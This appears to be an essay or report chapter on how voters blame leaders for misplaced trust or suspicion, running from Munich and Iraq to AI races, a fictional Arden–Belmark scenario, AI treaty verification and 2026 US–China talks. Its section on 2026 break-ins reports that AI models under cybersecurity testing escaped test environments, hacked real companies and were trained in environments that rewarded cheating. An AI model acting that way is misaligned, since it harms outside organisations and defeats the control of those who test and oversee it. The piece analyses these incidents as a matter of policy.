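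Munich may have pushed some leaders into errors of this kind. Anthony Eden, who had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 partly over Chamberlain's approach to the dictators, became prime minister and compared Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser to them. He sent British troops to seize the Suez Canal in November 1956, stopped under American pressure, and resigned two months later, citing ill health. After leaving office, Lyndon Johnson told his biographer Doris Kearns that withdrawing from Vietnam would have meant doing what Chamberlain had done. His account is self-serving, but it suggests that a leader can fear one kind of blame so much that he brings another on himself, since the war had made Johnson unpopular enough to give up on running again in 1968.

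### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was a war of choice, not simply a case of misjudging a rival. Americans could think Iran was dangerous and still oppose the war. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews polls from its first two months. Early in the war, 61 percent of people told Fox News that Iran posed a real threat to national security. But 59 percent told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and only 27 percent told CNN that the government had made enough effort at diplomacy.

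Opinion of the war formed quickly. After three weeks, 59 percent told Pew that using force had been the wrong decision, and in late April 61 percent called it a mistake in a poll for ABC and the *Washington Post*. People could judge the war by whether it had been necessary when it began and by how it was hurting them, without knowing what Iran would have done if the United States had kept negotiating.

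But President Donald Trump's approval rating fell only from 41 to 39 percent between the start of the war and early April. Many opponents of the war must already have disapproved of him, so he had little support among them to lose. Ramsay and Gallagher add that his tariffs and immigration enforcement were also unpopular, which makes the war's effect hard to isolate. His rating began to drop again in late July, after heavier fighting killed several Americans.

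The November midterm elections were a stronger test. NBC's exit poll found that 63 percent of voters thought military action had been the wrong decision, and 82 percent of those people voted Democratic (Thies, 2026, *Exit Poll*). The war was crucial to their vote for 34 percent, a major factor for 40 percent and a minor one for 19 percent (MacKinnon, 2026, *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout*).

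Those figures don't show how many votes the war changed, because someone who had already decided to vote Democratic had reason to call a Republican president's war wrong and important. Voters in the exit poll favored Democrats by about 54 to 44, calculated from Thies's numbers, but the poll can't show what the margin would have been without the war.

Other evidence suggests the war mattered less. Writing for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals*, concluded that the economy had driven the Republican losses, and Vespa (2026), in *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?*, reported polling in which the cost of living was voters' leading concern. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. Asking people how much the war mattered encourages them to say that it did, while asking for their main concern makes them weigh it against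 every other issue. The two explanations also overlap, because gas prices rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Ramsay and Gallagher found that opposition to the war went well beyond gas prices, but some people who voted on the cost of living were probably voting partly on the war.

Senior Republicans seem to have drawn different lessons from their midterm defeat. According to ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026), Vice President JD Vance blamed the war, while Trump said he would "do it again." Trump was not on the ballot and the Constitution bars him from another term, so Republican candidates for Congress bore the electoral consequences of his decision. A president in that position has less to fear from being blamed for trusting or distrusting wrongly, though Vance may have to answer for the war if he runs in 2028.

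### Intelligence agencies between two kinds of failure

Critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. An agency that has just missed a threat starts to warn more readily, which produces false alarms. When critics blame it for those false alarms, it becomes more reluctant to warn and misses the next threat.

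A made-up example shows why this helps so little. Suppose an agency judges rivals by how suspicious they look, and cheats look more suspicious on average than honest rivals, but with a lot of overlap. If the agency warns on weak evidence, it catches 93 percent of cheats but also accuses 50 percent of honest rivals. If it demands stronger evidence, it accuses only 7 percent of honest rivals but misses half of the cheats. Changing the policy trades one kind of error for the other without making the agency any better at telling the rivals apart. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to record their forecasts as probabilities and measure their accuracy over many cases, so that critics can judge them by that record instead of by the latest disaster.

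For the same reason, a president who signs an AI agreement might benefit from publishing the analysts' estimate of the risk. It would do little to defend the president in the week after a blackout, but investigators might give it more weight a year later.

September 11 also shows that the public can blame an agency for a missed threat without blaming the president. Ramsay and Gallagher note that George W. Bush's approval rose 39 points after the attacks, to 90 percent. This is the clearest case of Americans rallying around a leader who had failed to see an attack coming, though it did not involve misplaced trust, since al-Qaeda had not broken an agreement.

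Such a rally may not last. President Jimmy Carter's approval jumped 26 points after Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. A year later the hostages were still captive, and Carter lost the election badly, though inflation hurt him too. A president cheated by Belmark might likewise be very popular for a few weeks and then lose support for as long as Belmark kept its lead.

### Visibility or direction

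In these cases, whether a leader trusted or distrusted too much is a poor predictor of the political result. Munich ruined Chamberlain's reputation, but Nixon and Clinton suffered almost no political damage for trusting rivals that deceived them. Suspicion contributed to the end of Eden's career and to Bush's party losing control of Congress, while Kennedy may have gained from it. The visibility of the failure is a better predictor, because leaders or their parties suffered when people could see the failure and tell when it happened, and whoever was responsible was still in power.

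This doesn't remove the blame asymmetry, because an error's visibility depends partly on whether the leader was too trusting or too suspicious. Every mistake of suspicion that brought heavy blame was a war, with a clear start, a commander in chief and casualties. The missile gap was an arms race, and nobody lost office for believing in it. Unless an AI race led to a preventive war, it would look much more like the missile gap than like Iraq. A leader could then reasonably expect less blame for racing needlessly than for being cheated, even if voters had no special dislike of misplaced trust.

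Obvious errors also tended to do obvious harm. The Soviet germ weapons and the missile gap killed no Americans directly, while the Iraq war killed thousands. So we can't tell from these cases whether people were responding to how obvious the mistake was or to how much it had hurt them. The second telling of Arden's story, in which forty people die because a company rushed its testing, combines obvious harm with an error that nobody can see. None of the six cases has that combination, though it matters most for judging how voters would treat a leader who fueled an AI race.

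### Errors that never became cases

A list of known errors leaves out leaders whose rivals cheated and were never caught, so it makes misplaced trust look more politically dangerous than it was. It probably distorts the record of misplaced suspicion even more, because a government that turns down an honest offer rarely learns that the offer was honest.

In March 1952 Stalin proposed reunifying Germany as a neutral state. The Western powers and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, suspected a trick to keep West Germany out of the Western alliance, and the powers did not take up the offer. Germany stayed divided for another 38 years. Historians who have searched the Soviet archives still disagree about whether Stalin meant it, though many think he did not.

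If Stalin was sincere when he offered in 1952 to let Germany reunify as a neutral state, rejecting the offer was one of the century's most damaging errors of suspicion. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, opposed the offer, and in the election the following year his party raised its share of the vote from 31 to 45 percent.

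## Who has been blamed for AI harms so far

AI systems have begun to cause damage, and companies, officials and critics have argued about whose fault it was. To count any of it as race harm, someone has to show that fear of a rival shortened a schedule or weakened a safeguard, that this change altered what people actually put to use, and that the omitted step would have prevented or at least reduced the damage.

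The invented blackout in Arden meets all three conditions, if we suppose that longer testing would have exposed the flaw. In a real accident, each condition would be open to doubt. Suppose voters see a 60 percent chance that fear of a rival caused the rush, a 70 percent chance that the rush then changed the product, and an 80 percent chance that the missing test would have caught the flaw. They should put the chance of race harm at only about one in three, even though they think each part is more likely than not.

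Blaming a national leader also requires tracing the harm to a decision to race another state. Companies in the same country compete for customers, investors and staff, and would do so even if no foreign rival existed. Harm from that competition can be traced to chief executives, and perhaps to a government that failed to regulate them, but not to such a decision. Even in Arden, where the competitor was foreign, the president could argue that a cap on training wouldn't have stopped two companies from rushing to sell control systems.

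People's stated reasons for removing AI safeguards may not be their real ones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Abiri notes that companies cite China too, and a company that simply wants fewer rules has a reason to do so. An investigator would have to ask whether the company would have kept the safeguard if it had no rival.

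### Eight break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their AI models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in sealed environments, but the environments had live internet access. Irregular, a security company, had built the tests for all three.

| Company | Incidents | When the company acknowledged them | Cause it gave |
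|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January | July 30 and September 9 | A misconfigured test, and later also its models' behavior |
| Meta | One | August 5 | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Three, all in May | September 18 | Little detail, but it mentioned changes to its partner's testing |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but says Anthropic would make its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) named Irregular as the source of the error. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, a Google vice president told Sabin (2026) that the company had contacted the victims and worked with its partner on the changes. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin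 that the labs and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards.

These harms were easy to miss. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them about seven weeks later, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

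The missing precaution is the easiest part of the race-harm test to establish. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it believed the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet. What the company put to use had also changed, since it ran powerful models in an environment that it wrongly thought was isolated. It had deliberately turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, but a company in no hurry might have done the same.

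There is much less evidence that fear of a rival caused the mistake. The closest is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that by spring the company was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them." Some of these rewarded cheating, and Anthropic suspected that the ones it missed had contributed to the incidents. But it named no competitor as the reason for the pace, and it slowed down in April, freezing changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. The September assessment looked for a single root cause in training and didn't find one.

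A source who spoke to CNN (2026) about Meta's incident said that more capable models need more complex tests, which leave more room for mistakes. This explanation doesn't depend on competition with a rival, because the same would happen if development were slower, although testers would have longer to fix their mistakes before the next model arrived.

The journalist Courtney Rozen reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was leaving the industry, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI advances without acting responsibly, and that a colleague at Anthropic publicly agreed. Both companies are American, so the blame falls on their executives and not directly on a president's policy on China.

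All these incidents happened during tests that companies run partly for safety. A company that cared only about speed might have run fewer tests and had fewer break-ins to report, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how recklessly a company is racing.

### Whom the critics blamed

Most of the political criticism followed OpenAI's earlier and more alarming disclosure, on July 21, that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this from the incidents at Meta and Anthropic because OpenAI's models reached the internet on their own through an unknown flaw.

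Members of Congress blamed the companies first. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that misconfigurations by testing partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high." Her long list of questions covers Meta's approval procedures, its monitoring and its contacts with federal agencies, but not competition with China. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) told Zuckerberg and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that their companies were breaking their own promises to stop and were "still racing ahead." Congressman Lieu (2026), in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, also called on the companies to slow "their race" and listed bills that would put new duties on developers, including one that would make them report serious incidents within seven days.

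The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* reports that critics from both parties blamed President Trump or his staff for the government's weak response. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, thought White House and national security officials were too close to the companies. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he believed the companies' owners were on his side. Gregorio Casar, a Democratic congressman, called Trump "asleep at the wheel."

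Critics blamed Trump for neglect and for his ties to donors without having to prove that the AI race caused harm. Those charges are easier to explain than a chain of events from China policy to a test server. In the threshold model, this corresponds to voters who blame a leader for some of the harm whether or not the race was needless. A president can clearly lose some standing over an AI accident even if no one establishes what the rival would have done.

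The press drew most of the links to the government's race policy, and those links were loose. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the OpenAI incident alongside officials' claims that any slowdown would help China, and compared this with the nuclear arms race. It did not argue that those claims had left the test environment insecure.

Trump used the race as a defense. Johnson (2026) reports in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that on September 21 he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to stifle the industry's growth. Johnson also describes an earlier executive order that set up voluntary testing of some models before release. Industry supporters had delayed and altered the order so that government review would not hold up new models. The weakened order can't have caused the incidents at Google or most of those at Anthropic,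 because Trump issued it in June, after they happened. An earlier and stricter rule might have prevented them.

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate blamed the government for abruptly restricting an AI company, which is closer to the opposite of racing. On August 3, 2026, they wrote to the administration that it could not be passive after the OpenAI incident. But they spent more of the letter on a June 12 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models over a security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. The senators complained that such sudden and secretive decisions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order.

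Critics could assign blame for the Commerce Department's order within weeks because it had a date, a responsible department and an apparent beneficiary in China. The pressures that might have contributed to the break-ins had none of these. This fits the idea that leaders get more blame for restraint that seems to help a rival than for haste. The evidence is only one letter, though, and the senators objected to the secrecy as much as to the caution and said they would support clear rules.

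A government can also arrange in advance for someone else to be blamed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making developers liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. Barack Obama objected that the country doesn't treat airlines or drug companies that way. If an approved drug kills someone, people can trace the approval to the regulator, but a government that leaves safety to the courts makes no such decision. Fear of blame could therefore discourage a president from licensing AI models for the same reason it discourages signing a treaty.

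Liability may not work well enough to justify that approach. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were still debating in October whether an old computer-crime law, consumer-protection rules or a new statute could apply to the companies.

### The school in Minab

No one has reported much lasting damage from the break-ins. The strike on a school in Minab, during the 2026 war on Iran, killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system that includes AI, from the software company Palantir, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

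Nobody has settled what went wrong. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

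If the intelligence was out of date, checking the site again would probably have saved the children. Such checks may have been feasible, since 42 analysts working around the clock could give each of 1,000 targets an hour of review within a day. But it is unclear whether AI changed the decision. It could have picked the school, failed to flag an old record or had nothing to do with the error.

Militaries can strike the wrong target without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps to locate a different building. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

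The hurry in Minab also had two possible causes. Commanders wanted to hit Iran quickly, which is a reason for haste in any war, with or without an AI race. The Pentagon has also wanted to adopt AI faster than China. Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment suggests rivalry may have affected how much caution the department required. To attribute the harm in Minab to the race, investigators would have to find that this attitude removed a particular check, and no public evidence shows that it did.

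If investigators found this, the harm would be easier to trace to national leaders than the break-ins were, because the government was using the system. A president couldn't blame a company for rushing a product to market. But the Pentagon began Maven in 2017, and later administrations of both parties continued it, so several presidents could share responsibility for relying on it.

### The person nearest the machine

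Every explanation officials gave for Minab faults someone close to the strike, who failed to update a file, ignored a warning, or trusted the software too much. Even "over-reliance on AI" puts more blame on the user than on the tool or the leaders who wanted the military to adopt it quickly.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions.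 Much of the discussion afterward focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish studied a few cases in detail, which can show how an operator comes to be blamed but not how often this happens. Experiments give her some support. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

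A fatal 2018 accident in Arizona fits the pattern and also involved competition between governments. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

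Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber's test cars in 2016 after California stopped them for lacking permits, and he contrasted his state's approach with California's regulation. Federal investigators later listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash that killed Herzberg. Voters reelected Ducey by 14 points less than eight months after the crash. One death was unlikely to decide an election about schools and taxes, and Ducey had suspended Uber's testing within days. Still, he had loosened control to attract a technology from a rival state, and this seems to have done him almost no political harm.

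In the 2026 break-ins, Irregular was in the operator's position. Its report attributed one incident to "human oversight," and security experts criticized the report, with one calling it "full of excuses," according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. But senators refused to let Meta and the other large companies use the contractor to avoid blame. Anthropic also shifted some of the blame toward itself. In July it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but in September it said its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

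Talk of AI "going rogue" also lets people blame the AI itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that such language obscures the difference between real autonomy and a badly designed reward for a task people had assigned. If the public sees a model as a disobedient agent, it may blame the model as the last wrongdoer in the chain and pay less attention to the people who built and tested it.

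The pattern Elish describes, in which blame falls on the people nearest a failure, gives leaders one more reason to fear misplaced trust. A president who signs an agreement is among the people nearest to its failure, while the people nearest when a race goes wrong are testers, analysts and safety operators.

### If the rival would race anyway

A leader who races to build AI has another defense, which would hold even if an investigation fully explained an accident. If the rival was going to race regardless, much of the danger would have existed anyway, because a loss of control in either country could harm both.

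Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over ten years depends on Arden and Belmark as follows.

| | Belmark holds back | Belmark races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden holds back** | 2% | 6% |
| **Arden races** | 6% | 10% |

If Belmark is certain to race, Arden's decision to race raises the danger from 6 to 10 percent. Arden's president can truthfully say that more than half of that danger would exist anyway. Belmark's leader can say the same about Arden, so each can use the other as an excuse.

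Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does. Racing makes the opponent more likely to race, while deterrence and offers of cooperation can make it less likely to.

Suppose Belmark has a 90 percent chance of racing if Arden races, but only a 40 percent chance if Arden holds back. The danger is then 9.6 percent if Arden races and 3.6 percent if it doesn't, so the president's choice to race adds 6 points. If Belmark had a 90 percent chance of racing regardless, the danger would be 5.6 percent if Arden held back, and racing would add only 4 points. So a third of the danger added by Arden's decision comes through Belmark's reaction.

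This is a good answer to the claim that one leader's choice hardly matters, provided the rival is open to influence. China may be, if Rendall and colleagues are right about its intentions. But the reply is a weak source of blame, because voters would have to hold their own president responsible for a decision Belmark's government made.

Companies also have an interest in keeping attention on the rival. Rendall and colleagues quote an essay Zuckerberg published on August 10, five days after Meta disclosed its break-in, in which he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

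### What voters wanted, and what they voted on

Surveys suggest the public might not accept the race as an excuse for weak safety rules. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project in spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. But nearly eight in ten also thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a president could claim public support for pursuing either goal.

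People also seem to distrust everyone who might be responsible. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Lieu wrote in 2026 that a strong majority of Americans wanted real accountability for big technology companies. These views about whom to trust or control don't show how people would divide the blame between a company and a president after a disaster. A voter who expects little from either might blame both or neither.

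Voters were much more decisive about data centers. On November 3, 2026, they considered 41 local measures in ten states to restrict construction and sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

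Residents can see a data center and compare their electricity bills. They can decide they don't want one nearby without knowing whether China would have kept an agreement. They could also vote to stop a project before it did any harm, while someone worried about rushed safety testing has no similar measure to vote on. Similarly, Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward disaster aid that reaches them directly but not preparedness that helps everyone.

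The results show that people will vote against the burdens of a national goal even when the goal is popular. They do not show that people blame leaders for racing, because the votes were about buildings, not politicians. A president could lose dozens of such votes and remain popular in the same towns. The 41 places were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already care enough about the subject to put it there.

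## Leaders' statements on AI agreements, and how cheating would be found

Residents can see a data center being built near their town, but a rival that broke an AI agreement would try to hide the violation. In the first version of Arden's story, the president's critics can point to a factory, photographs and a date. Other ways of cheating would leave them much less evidence.

### Hidden data centers

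A very large data center is almost impossible to hide. Construction takes months, and the cooling equipment on the roof shows roughly how much power the chips inside use. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the largest American sites since 2025 using satellite images and building permits. An intelligence agency should be able to do the same abroad and estimate when work began.

Belmark's factory was too small for satellites to detect reliably. At typical speeds, its 8,000 chips would need about ten weeks to match the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Matching the largest training runs of 2025, which were roughly 25 times bigger, would take about five years. A cheat could still get ahead at that pace, because an honest partner would not be advancing under the cap.

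*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or still need serious testing. Devices attached to declared chips reveal little about undeclared ones, so finding a secret site would probably depend on an informant, who might come forward in the first month or never.

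### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is this wide even though few companies make advanced chips, which should make them easy to count.

Cheating would be possible even with good records. Suppose Belmark declares a million chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. The other 10,000 might be broken, sold or miscounted, or they might fill a secret site that satellites could barely detect.

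Investigators can sometimes prove smuggling quickly. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a China-linked scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. The scheme had ended only that May. Other suspicions stay unproven for years. Investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges or court filings were public by December 1, 2026, and the suspicion may be wrong.

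These cases involve American export controls, which China never promised to respect. Under a treaty, investigators would have to show that the rival's government had ordered the smuggling or knowingly allowed it, not just that a company moved the chips.

### Training spread over many sites

A rival could split a forbidden training run among many small sites. Companies normally keep their chips together because they must exchange huge amounts of data. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets groups of chips work separately and combine their results less often. In a test with eight groups, it cut communication by a factor of 500.

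Prime Intellect used a version of this in 2024 to train a model on computers on three continents, though with hundreds of times less computing than GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concludes that enormous training runs across about two dozen sites are feasible. Its plan uses large sites and a dedicated network, which outsiders might notice. Someone cheating would want smaller sites and have to accept slower training.

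Inspectors who found one of these sites would still have to prove that it was working with the others. Belmark could say that one building served a bank and another a weather office. Even after a full confession, people could disagree about whether the breach occurred when the first site started or when the total passed the cap.

### Better algorithms

A rival can also get ahead without extra chips by finding better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years, and a site with so few chips would be very hard to find.

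Secret sites may benefit less from algorithmic progress than this implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of that progress depends on scale, and that small models have gained far less from it than people had assumed.

Outsiders would see only a surprisingly good model. The rival could credit its engineers. That might be true, and if so, the rival would have broken no promise unless the agreement also restricted research. Arden's voters might still feel cheated and blame the president for a bad deal.

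| | What people might see | Time to discovery | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center | Construction, power lines, cooling | Months | What the chips are computing |
| Small data center | Unusual power use, an informant's evidence | Months to never | Whether to believe the informant |
| Smuggled chips | Missing stock, shipping records | Months to years | Whether the government was involved |
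| Many linked sites | Network traffic, similar patterns of power use | Years, perhaps never | Whether the sites worked together |
| Better algorithms | A surprisingly capable model | When the rival releases or uses it | Whether anyone cheated |

The times are rough judgments, but they suggest that when a leader wrongly trusts a rival, the date of signing is always known, while the date of the betrayal is only sometimes clear. The claim that cheating would be obvious holds for large buildings but is much weaker for everything else.

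### Disputed breaches and late discoveries

Arden's intelligence agency might be certain about the factory but unable to convince the public. Publishing the photographs could expose the engineer who took them. Belmark could admit to having a data center but deny using it for training, and only the records on its chips would show whether the denial was true. The president who signed the agreement would also want to doubt the evidence, while the opposition would want to believe it.

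The treaty could settle some of this in advance by requiring each side to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within ten days. Refusing them would then itself be a breach, with an exact date. This would help deter cheating, but it would also make the president easier to blame if the other side cheated, so a president worried about blame would have a reason to prefer vaguer terms.

Slow discovery of cheating can protect the leader who signs an agreement. Suppose Arden's president signs one year into a four-year term, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes any cheating. The chance of exposure before the term ends is 27 percent. In the threshold model, with equal losses from the two errors, this raises the highest risk of cheating the president would accept from 11 to 32 percent. If the yearly chance of exposure is 25 percent, the president would accept a risk of up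 to 18 percent.

A successor may then discover the cheating, and have to explain what happened and deal with a stronger rival. A successor from the other party can blame the old president and has every reason to publicize the evidence, while one from the same party may prefer to ask for more analysis. Either would be less able to blame the old president if they had praised or renewed the agreement themselves, as Democrats and Republicans found when they argued over North Korea's bomb.

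### Three summits in 2026

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk, to report incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. No leader of either country has signed anything like Arden's cap.

Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in mid-May. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also did not mention AI in his ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

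Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* adds that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent. The official statements on the May agreement contain no protocol and no limit on what either country may build.

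*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent was to lead the American side in talks with China planned for mid-September, the first between the two governments in Trump's second term to be entirely about AI. Xi then visited Washington. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

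Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that both governments confirmed the channel. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an accident could therefore deny breaking any promise.

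On September 29, five days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said the United States was ahead of every other country, including China, and that he wanted to "keep it that way." He added that cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. His remarks made a cap look very unlikely, though they did not strictly contradict the summit, since a line for reporting accidents doesn't limit what anyone builds.

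The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention a military agreement.

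Bessent described the understanding inconsistently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he applies it at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to a "major military operation." Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a screen while software chose the target. If China broke this understanding, the American public would probably never know, so Trump risked very little blame by agreeing to it. Agreeing also had very few other downsides for him, which is a simpler explanation for why he did it.

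### The reasons leaders give

Leaders and their advisers could refuse an AI agreement because they fear blame, expecting opponents to attack them for signing. They could also refuse for reasons other than fear of blame, such as expecting the rival to cheat, wanting to keep a lead, or wanting to protect companies at home that the agreement would hurt.

Trump gave the American lead and the companies as his reasons. In mid-September he had already said that he did not want to give up that lead, and had blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces," according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China." Bessent argued that a lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

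Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, puts more emphasis on the fear of being cheated. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he doubts that Beijing would keep an agreement and thinks it would be impossible to check whether it did.

| Reason for refusing | Who gave it | Would it remain if the rival were sure to comply? |
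|---|---|---|
| The rival would cheat | McGuire | No |
| Keeping the lead | Trump, Johnson, Bessent | Yes |
| Harm to US companies | Trump | Yes |
| Attacks at home | None of these | Partly, since doves can lose approval even when a rival reciprocates |

Trump's reasons would apply even if he trusted Xi completely. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct, he seems to be hoping for the 4 from racing alone rather than trying to avoid the 0 from being cheated. His reasons don't show that he fears blame, but they don't rule it out either, because politicians seldom admit to such a fear.

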